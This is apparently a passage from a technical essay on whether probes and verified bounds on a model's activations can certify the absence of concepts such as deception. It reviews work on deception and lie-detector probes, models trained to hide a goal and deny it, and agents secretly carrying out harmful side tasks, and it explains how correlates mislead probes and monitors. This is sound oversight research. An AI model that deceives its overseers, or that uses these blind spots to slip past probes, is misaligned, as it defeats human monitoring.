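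Informational absence therefore depends mostly on the prompt. If the prompt determines whether the concept is present, so does the activation. If the concept is the result of a later coin toss, neither the prompt nor the activation gives any information about it. The prompt presumably determines whether a model intends to deceive, if models have such intentions, because with fixed weights everything the model computes from a prompt is a function of that prompt.

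A probe can miss much of the information that activations carry about a concept. Its average log loss (the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer) is never below H(C | h), so subtracting it from H(C) gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about parts of speech, training 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and keeping the best. For Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 bits for fastText vectors, which depend only on the word itself. They assume that BERT's activations determine the word, which means the activations carry at least as much information as the fastText vectors. The shortfall therefore came from the probes and their limited training data. BERT had the higher estimate in only five of the eleven languages.

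### Information relative to a class of readers

Mutual information does not depend on how much computation it takes to extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with encrypted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. In practice, a reader can use only the plain text.

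Their repair is to fix a family V of readers. Each reader f takes an activation and returns a probability for each value of C. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that readers in V can approach:

H_V(C | h) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(C | h).

Let H_V(C) be the same quantity when the readers receive no activation. The usable information is then I_V(h → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | h). This equals the mutual information if V contains every possible reader. If V contains only logistic regressions, a value of zero means linear absence, with prediction quality measured by log loss. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies this framework to probes, with the probe family as V.

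Computation can create usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. The network with two hidden neurons from the previous section is an example. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the concept again be "the inputs differ by more than 0.5". The concept is present in a quarter of cases, so its entropy H(C) is 0.81 bits.

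| What the reader receives | Mutual information with the concept | Usable by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, x₁ and x₂ | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |
| The hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂ | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |

The zero arises because inputs with and without the concept have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), and in that case logistic regression cannot improve on guessing the base rate. The theorem on linear erasure relies on the same condition. The conclusion depends on how predictions are scored. A rule that reports the concept whenever x₂ − x₁ exceeds 0.5 detects half of the inputs with the concept and raises no false alarms, so it is more accurate than a constant guess even though logistic regression gains nothing in log loss.

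Usable information is also much easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that for families of limited complexity, such as linear readers, an estimate from N samples is probably close to the true value, and its error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Ordinary data can therefore support a claim of linear absence. But *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information, so zero usable information for linear readers does not imply zero for more capable ones.

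The best choice of probe family depends on whether one wants to show that a concept is present or absent. Yetman compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, so a simple probe's success suggests that the much larger model could use the information. But an adult may still find the way when the child gets lost, so a simple probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent. Showing absence requires probes at least as capable as the layers after the one being probed, because those layers could turn the information into behaviour.

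Yetman calls the failure of a single probe poor evidence of absence, but treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong, though defeasible, evidence that the information is missing. Given the injectivity theorem, the second inference seems too strong for any information that the prompt determines. Repeated failures are evidence only about usable information.

### What a probe shows about a missing distinction

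Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, approaches the problem through the distinctions an observer can draw. If two inputs put an observer in the same internal state, anything the observer computes from that state is the same for both. Corollary 16 applies this to a probe p that reads a model's activation h(x). If p(h(x)) differs from p(h(x′)), then h(x) differs from h(x′), so the model distinguishes the two inputs. If the probe's outputs are equal, the model may or may not distinguish them. The probe can show that the model lacks a distinction only where it never gives the same output for two different activations that the model can produce.

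A linear probe does not necessarily fail by this standard, even though a GPT-2 activation can move in 767 of its 768 dimensions, all those at right angles to w, without changing the reading. Two activations share a reading only if their difference is exactly at right angles to w. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, almost every choice of w gives their distinct activations different readings. With unlimited precision, the reading would then identify the prompt.

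But real readings have limited precision. A 16-bit reading has at most 65,536 possible values, about half the number of tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary, so even some single-token prompts must share a reading. Verifiers also usually work on continuous regions, such as the one Ladner and Althoff built around a sentence and its synonyms. If the activations over such a region fill two or more dimensions, no continuous function can map each activation to a single number without giving some of them the same value.

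When a verified bound keeps the probe's output on one side of the threshold throughout a region, every input in that region gets the same verdict, so the verdict carries no information about anything that varies within the region.

Mahran's condition is stricter than a certificate for one concept requires. A probe can safely give thousands of activations the same output if they don't differ on the concept, so it is enough to assume that the probe never misses the concept. The injectivity theorem also implies that a stricter probe would find little, because if every prompt has its own activation, no distinction between prompts is missing from the model. Mahran accepts that distinctions can be this easy to draw. A system that merely copies its input separates all inputs, so drawing a distinction is necessary for competence but not sufficient.

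### Neurons that respond to an absence

Low activity can carry information. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a positive signal from somewhere else. For example, a neuron that supports the answer "Irish setter" can be activated by a setter's features and suppressed by another breed's snout.

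In one experiment on image classifiers, researchers took the 100 images that most activated each neuron or channel in the last layer before the classification output and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In VGG19, the mean activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch and to 0.94 with the patches that activated the neuron least. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 and 0.03, respectively. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where the mean fell from −0.14 to −0.18 and −0.24. Choosing patches for their low activation makes some drop likely, but the size of the drop in the first two networks shows that added content can suppress a neuron.

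A second experiment shows that input absence does not imply causal absence, because a concept can affect a model's output on images that do not contain it. In a training set of skin-lesion images, every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. Hesse and colleagues first applied a standard correction, which penalises the model for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. When they added patches to malignant images, the corrected model classified only 17% of those images correctly. It had apparently learned to treat the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the model for this too raised the figure to 43%.

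These experiments cover only image classifiers, and Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work, but the point about low values holds for any probe. In the two-neuron network, the probe on h₁ reads exactly zero on 80% of the region X. The concept is present in 37.5% of those inputs and in none of the inputs where the probe reads above zero. Within the region the proof covers, the lowest reading is therefore evidence that the concept is present.

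### Which senses a verified bound could bear on

A verified bound provides no evidence about informational absence, because it limits one number computed from the activation and does not constrain the rest. It does not establish linear absence even for the direction it covers, because a reading can stay below the threshold for every input and still separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it. For example, subtracting 100 from the constant b lowers every reading by 100 and makes almost any bound true, but the weighted sum predicts the concept exactly as well as before.

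It can support input absence, but only as strongly as the probe's record on similar inputs allows.

A bound on the probe's output could establish causal absence if the layers after the probe respond to the concept only through the weighted sum w·h + b, and only when that sum exceeds the threshold. A proof that the sum never exceeds the threshold would then show that the model makes no causal use of the concept anywhere in the region. If Harding's criteria are read as necessary conditions for representation, the proof would also establish representational absence there. Both assumptions about the later layers are empirical claims about a particular model, and encoded absences are a reason to doubt the second, since a network can also respond to low values.

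## Does the probe read the concept or something that goes with it?

A probe can score very well without reading the concept. If another feature accompanied the concept in nearly all the training examples, a probe that reads that feature will do about as well on similar test examples. A verified bound on the probe's output then mostly bounds that feature, so it can rule out the concept only where the concept never occurs without the feature.

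### Why a probe gives weight to a correlate

A probe can rely on a correlate of the concept even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Their Lemma 3.1 is about the maximum-margin probe, the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The result also extends to logistic regression, which approaches the same boundary on perfectly separable examples, under mild conditions, if training continues indefinitely.

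The lemma has four assumptions:

- The activations are fixed, and the concept's features occupy different coordinates from all other features.
- The concept's features alone separate the training examples perfectly with a flat boundary.
- The activations are centred on zero, so the probe needs no constant.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of the best concept-only probe, the correlate also separates the two labels with a flat boundary.

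These conditions are about as favourable to the probe as possible, since using the correlate doesn't improve accuracy. The maximum-margin probe still gives the correlate a nonzero weight.

The proof takes the best concept-only probe and tilts it slightly towards the correlate. Let w be the concept-only weights, scaled so that the nearest examples score exactly 1 on the correct side of the boundary. Tilt the weights by an angle t without changing their length ‖w‖. A nearest example now scores

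cos t + ‖w‖ β sin t,

where β is positive and measures how far the correlate places that example on the correct side. For a small tilt, the loss from the first term is about t²/2 and the gain from the second is about ‖w‖βt, so the gain is larger. Examples farther from the boundary started with scores above 1 and stay above 1 if the tilt is small enough. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the concept-only probe, which means that the concept-only probe was not the maximum-margin one.

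Kumar and colleagues also proved a converse. When a single number carries the concept, the probe uses the correlate only if the correlate separates the labels among the nearest examples.

### A proof about the correlate

Suppose the concept feature is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, the correlate is 2 or −2, and the two always have the same sign in training. Every positive example is then (1, 2) and every negative example is (−1, −2). The maximum-margin probe has weights of 0.2 for the concept and 0.4 for the correlate, which give readings of 1 and −1. Its boundary lies 2.24 from the nearest example, compared with 1 for a probe that reads only the concept. The difference-of-means method produces weights in the same proportion.

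In a region where the correlate is fixed at −2 and the concept feature can be anything from −1 to 1, the reading is 0.2 times the concept feature, minus 0.8, so it is provably at most −0.6. The concept feature would have to reach 4, four times its training value, for the reading to reach a threshold of 0. The bound therefore holds even where the concept is fully present, so the proof certifies only that the correlate is absent.

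The probe in the earlier two-neuron network did not respond to part of the concept because that part never varied in training. Here the probe responds to the concept in the right direction, but the correlate has a larger effect on its output.

More varied training data can fix this, though how much it helps depends on the fitting method. Adding a single positive example at (1, −2), where the concept occurs without its correlate, changes the maximum-margin weights to 1 and 0. The difference of means barely changes. If one of 100 positive examples is at (1, −2) and the rest are at (1, 2), the ratio of its weights is 2 to 3.96 instead of 2 to 4. Even with maximum-margin fitting, the correlate keeps some weight if the added example is too easy to classify. Adding (3, −2) instead, where the concept is unusually strong, gives weights of 0.5 and 0.25.

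### False alarms and misses

The example probe gives a false alarm at (−1, 2), where the concept is absent but the reading is 0.6, and it misses the concept at (1, −2), where the concept is present but the reading is −0.6.

False alarms and misses affect a certificate differently. If the region contains a false alarm, the bound is false and a sound verifier will not prove it, so false alarms can prevent a proof but cannot make a proved bound misleading. Misses never prevent a proof, and every occurrence of the concept inside a certified region is a miss. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms makes the bound easier to prove but usually adds misses.

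Yetman illustrates mutual information with smoke and fire. Mutual information is symmetric, so smoke carries as much information about fire as fire does about smoke. A certificate of absence depends on only one direction of the relationship. The absence of smoke proves the absence of fire only if every fire produces smoke, but it does not matter how often smoke occurs without fire. A correlate that always accompanied the concept would therefore be enough for the certificate, but a probe's accuracy on ordinary data does not show that its correlate always accompanies the concept.

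### Accuracy when the concept is missing

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a representation has none of the concept's features. They first trained a text classifier on its main task, using only examples with the same value of the concept, so the classifier had no reason to use the concept. They then trained a probe for the concept on the classifier's activations.

In one experiment, the main task was to tell whether a sentence consisted of number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was the length of the sentence. In another, the main task was to tell whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Both experiments varied κ, the share of the probe's examples on which the task label and the concept label agreed. At κ = 0.5 the two labels were unrelated, and the probe was right about 50% of the time, as it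 should be when there is nothing to detect. The probe's accuracy rose with κ.

This is hard to avoid because a probe that reads only the task label is right on a share κ of examples, so at κ = 0.9 it would score 90% without any access to the concept. The correlation also inflated accuracy when the concept was available. In a third experiment, the probe's accuracy was about 94.5% at κ = 0.5 and rose as κ increased.

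The evidence that the features were "missing" is how the classifier was trained and the probe's chance-level accuracy at κ = 0.5. This evidence supports linear absence at most. The activations probably still carried some information about negation in a form the probe could not read. This does not weaken the result, because the probe's accuracy rose without any improvement in its access to that information.

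Kumar and colleagues propose a test for this problem. On examples where the concept and the correlate disagree, it compares the probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained while the correlate was held constant. The gap between the two accuracies widened as κ rose. The test takes little compute, and anyone relying on a verified bound should run it, but it works only for correlates that somebody has thought of and labelled.

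### Control tasks and negated sentences

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe shows that a model encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. No model encodes these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

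On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, was therefore 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity, which correlates strongly with its part of speech, is easier to read from the first layer.

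Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is too unlike real language to be a fair comparison. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which seems too strong because a control task tests for memorisation, not for correlates in general. The probe that read contradiction instead of negation would probably have done badly on random labels and so counted as selective.

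The problem of correlates appeared early in work on probes for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined two published methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". They tested LLaMA 30b, according to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Classifiers trained on plain statements failed on negated ones, including negations of statements from the training data.

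One possible explanation is that, among plain statements, truth coincides with whether the things mentioned go together. Paris and France go together in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe that detects this association will get the first right and the second wrong. Training on both kinds of statement removes this correlation. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) later reported a classifier that distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. Researchers therefore know how to fix the negation failure, but they found it only because somebody thought of testing negations.

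### What deception probes respond to

Many recent deception probes follow a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The researcher gives the model a short factual statement as its own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The reply is identical in both cases, so the probe cannot rely on its wording.

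Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this kind of probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The standard version had a mean AUROC of 0.689, with results ranging from 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, down to 0.374 on questions where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. A score of 0.374 is worse than chance and means the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception readings than lies.

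The standard probe's false alarms suggest why. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one example, the prompt told the model to play a Boeing spokesperson answering an airline executive, who asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it would miss a spokesperson who lies as instructed, because it would give the lie a low reading.

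*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), a position paper, reports a similar pattern. Its researchers wrote honest texts with features that people associate with deception, such as sarcasm and recited falsehoods. Published deception probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. By themselves, these false positives would only make a bound harder to prove. They matter for a certificate because a probe that responds to surface features may also miss deception that lacks them.

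Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is several different things. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, bluffing and white lies, and trained a probe on each. The results on the ten datasets were as follows.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Single best probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
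| Best of the 16 kinds for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound because nobody can choose a probe this way in advance. A fairer test used synthetic data in which the kind of deception was known. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but was among the three best probes for only eight of them. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, false alarms, tricks and white lies also gave strongly correlated readings, so there may be far fewer than 16 directions to bound.

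Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements accounted for 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes read an intent to deceive, but the same pattern would also appear if each wording introduced its own correlates. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, either because each kind of deception has its own readable direction or because each dataset has its own shortcut.

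Even a probe that detected falsehood perfectly could miss deception. Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models reliably deceive by making misleading statements that are not false. Bounding a falsehood probe's output could therefore certify at most that there are no lies.

### Turning the correlates against the probes

The most direct evidence about correlates comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They rebuilt linear probes from earlier papers and tested them on data in which truth conflicted with a suspected correlate. One suspected correlate was compliance with instructions. Because developers train models to be honest, a dishonest answer usually also breaks an instruction, so a probe might detect disobedience instead of dishonesty.

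Their compliance test gives the model a simple sum and a formatting rule, such as putting the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the incorrect answer, "[11]", follows it. They also tested role-play, with personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the easier version, each true answer follows an ordinary assistant prompt and each false answer follows a persona prompt, so a probe can succeed by distinguishing the prompts. In the harder version, both answers follow the persona prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means the probe ranks every true answer as more truthful than every false one.

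| Training data for the probe | Role-play, different prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| About 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus instructed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

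The first four rows are earlier probes, and all of them score respectably in the first column of results. On the compliance test, they rank wrong but obedient answers as more truthful than correct but disobedient ones. The probe with by far the most training data did worst, at 0.032. A verifier that bounded one of these probes' lie readings would most easily certify false but obedient answers, which are dangerous to certify.

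The last row is a new probe from von Klinski and colleagues. The main change they made to the training data was to add yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so that the obedient answer is false. This is the same remedy as adding (1, −2) to the worked example. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is not surprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove that correlate, but its performance on role-play also improved.

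It would still be a mistake to conclude that the new probe reads only truth. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for correlates, yet it scored 0.171 on role-play with a shared prompt. Something else was misleading it, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that many correlates remain to be found, including some that would defeat their own probe. (They also count role-played falsehoods as lies, measured against what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone who thinks that an actor does not lie would label some of these answers differently.)

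### Better probes from larger and more varied data

The best recent results are impressive, so the failures of older probes do not show that probes in general are poor detectors. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They balanced the two labels exactly, controlled for length and number of messages, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

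Much of the dataset's design separates deception from things that correlate with it. A typical transcript contains an honest or deceptive answer, then a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The dataset includes all four combinations of honest and deceptive answers with honest and deceptive replies, so a "Yes" can be true or false, and so can a reply that follows a lie.

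The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a harmful side task while doing ordinary work in SHADE-Arena (700 runs) and BashArena (3,140 runs). None of the training data came from either environment. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent's steps after the side task began than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data, so these detection rates may be somewhat optimistic. The probes were still improving with more training data when the researchers ran out of it.

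The probes also worked where the text could not reveal the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, plus one of their own. The probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving had earlier found that detectors without access to the model's written reasoning fell to a median balanced accuracy of 0.50–0.65 on models trained to lie.

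These results are strong evidence that activations contain a broad, usable signal of falsehood, but weaker evidence about linear probes, because three of the four designs were nonlinear, including a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens. The fourth averaged linear probes from several layers. It usually came within 0.05 of the others on large models, but on Kimi K3 it scored 0.89 and the two best designs scored 0.98. Most of the scores also compare the probe's output after the reply "Yes" with its output after "No", so a verifier would have to reason about two runs of the model at once to bound them.

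One of the hidden-goal models shows how a good probe can still fail to certify that a concept is absent. The model was trained to steer paying business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, with 2% false alarms, when the prompt marked the user as a business customer, but it flagged only 2% of denials when the prompt marked the user as a free customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona in some sense believes that it has no hidden goal. They may well be right, in which case the probe is reading belief correctly. But a low reading on every free-tier prompt would not show that the model has no hidden goal for other customers.

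In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten examples of the concept (positives) and hundreds or thousands of negatives. This matters for rare misbehaviour, where developers may have only a few confirmed cases. Compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The gain almost disappeared with 50 or more positives. Probes on larger models also tended to need fewer examples.

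Extra negatives mostly help with false alarms, however, because they can include the correlate without the concept. A probe can learn that the concept occurs without the correlate only from positive examples. With few positives, accidental correlates are common. If a model has 1,000 unrelated features that are each present half the time, about 125 will be present in all of any three positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim's results on a second spam dataset fit this concern, though the effect was small. At a 1% false-positive rate, probes trained with extra negatives caught about 3 percentage points less of the unfamiliar spam than probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim also warn that success with spam, a simple concept, does not guarantee success with complex misalignment.

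### From average accuracy to every input in a region

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss every case at the chosen threshold, as Gao's probe for planted instructions did. The miss rate is more useful, and it does place a limit on what a certified region can contain. Let m be the share of the concept's occurrences that the probe misses, measured on a realistic mix of inputs. Let P(C) be the share of inputs that contain the concept and P(X) the share that fall in the region X. If a verifier has proved that every reading in X is below the threshold, every occurrence of the concept in X is a miss. The share of inputs in X that contain the concept is therefore at most

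m · P(C) / P(X).

Suppose the probe misses 6% of occurrences and 1% of inputs contain the concept. If X covers half of all inputs, at most 0.12% of the inputs in X contain the concept, compared with 1% overall. If X covers 1% of inputs, the limit is 6%, six times the overall rate. If X covers less than 0.06% of inputs, every input in X could contain the concept.

The regions that verifiers can handle are of this last kind. All the rewordings of one prompt are a tiny fraction of what a deployed model receives, so a probe's average performance implies almost nothing about them. The many low readings inside such a region are also not independent evidence. If the prompt lacks the correlate, its rewordings probably lack it too, and the probe will miss the concept in all of them.

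Better testing can lower m, but not to zero. If a probe catches all 299 independent positive examples, one can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. If the concept is equally frequent, the limit would then be informative for regions covering more than 0.01% of inputs. Certifying a smaller region requires some reason other than a test score to think that the probe cannot miss the concept there.

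## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A concept can be decodable, meaning that a probe can correctly recover it from the activations, without affecting the model's output. Belinkov attributes this problem to researchers fitting the probe after training the model. The fitting doesn't involve the model's own task, so the probe can use any pattern that predicts the labels, even one that later layers ignore. Decodable but unused concepts are probably common in transformers, because the residual stream tends to keep what early layers add.

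### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data that made a chosen property useless, then checked whether a probe could still find it. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. They made a similar dataset in which every subject was singular, and another in which every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples of the full data.

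The results below are for a recurrent network that averages its internal states over the words of a sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Probe accuracy if the property varied in training | Probe accuracy if it never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the network's pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was again nearly the same whether or not tense had varied.

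Ravichander and colleagues also tried an artificial task, in which the model had to predict whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" did not affect the correct answer, yet a probe detected it well above chance, and more accurately in larger networks.

The probes in these experiments were small neural networks, so the exact figures do not apply to linear probes. The experiments show only that using the property did not help the models during training. A model trained only on the past tense might still produce different output for the present tense by accident. To find out, a researcher has to change the encoding and check whether the output changes.

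### Removing the information

The best-known test of this kind is amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Amnesic Probing*. It has four steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the space at right angles to the classifier's weights, so that this classifier can no longer distinguish the classes.
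3. Repeat with new classifiers until the latest one does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Run the rest of the model on the edited activations and compare its output with the original output.

Removing any large part of an activation may harm the model, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before any directions were removed.

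| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
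| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (about 0.09, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the raw accuracies are hard to compare because some properties are much easier to guess than others. But the phrase-boundary result alone refutes the assumption that a model uses whatever a linear probe can read.

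A null result at one layer does not show that the model never uses the property. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict and edited earlier layers, removing information about phrase boundaries harmed predictions most in layers 5 to 7. The information in the last layer may be left over from earlier computation.

### Adding a direction

A second test, called steering, adds a multiple of some direction to the activation and checks whether the output moves towards the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well the same directions detect and steer. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their directions came from the formula

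w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, Σ is the covariance of activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ discounts directions along which examples of the same class vary widely. As λ grows, w_λ approaches the plain difference of means.

A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so the directions have to be compared at strengths that produce equal side effects. Sadeghi and Becker did this by choosing strengths at which every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

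In all six combinations of model and concept, the best detector had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's preference between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means (99% to 111%).

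The best detector can be a poor steering direction. For example, suppose a concept sets a signal s to 1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, and the activation is (s + n, n), where n is unrelated noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first and recovers s exactly. But the concept changes only the first number, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). If later layers read only the first number, a push of length 1 along the difference of means changes it by 1. The same push along the probe's direction changes it by only 0.71, because part of the push changes the second number, which those layers don't use.

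The gap between what a probe reads and what the model uses can be much larger. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about real and invented entities, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A linear probe distinguished the two kinds perfectly from layer 5 onwards. The difference of means also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. When the behaviour was instead wrapping structured data in code markers, a single direction detected the markers and eliminated them in every test. That direction came from the model's output weights, not from a probe fitted to activations.

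Results on conflicting instructions are similar. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the direction that separated the cases best reached a steering success rate of only 0.156, whereas an average of four probes exceeded 0.65 in six of eight settings.

Failure to steer is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that a small push v changes the total probability of the words that express a concept by approximately

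σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv is the change that the push causes in the model's score for each word, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor is small if later layers barely respond to the push, the second if the concept's words have almost no probability in the current sentence, and the third is small or negative if the push favours other words.

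In experiments on four models and 50 concepts, a low first factor reduced the effect by 84% and a low second factor by 95%. A low third factor could make the push suppress the concept. A direction that the model uses can therefore fail the test just because no word for the concept fits the sentence. A related limit appears in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), where a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly but small pushes along its direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength. The model also gave no truthful answers in those trials without a push, so the test could not have detected a push that made it less truthful.

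Shafran and Geva also restricted probes to the 128 directions to which each model's output was most sensitive. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Ordinary probes apparently put much of their weight on directions that hardly affect the output.

### Swapping activations between matched inputs

The third test uses two inputs that differ only in the concept, and replaces part of one input's activation with the corresponding part of the other's. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) used pairs of sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" and "The queen from Paris said that". The researcher runs the model on the second sentence, saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the first. If the predicted next word changes from "he" to "she", the inserted activation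 carries information about gender that the model uses.

Swapping a whole activation shows that the information is somewhere in it. To test a probe's direction, the researcher swaps only the component along w. If w has length 1, h_t is the activation to be edited and h_s is the one from the other sentence, the edited activation is

h_t + (w·h_s − w·h_t)w.

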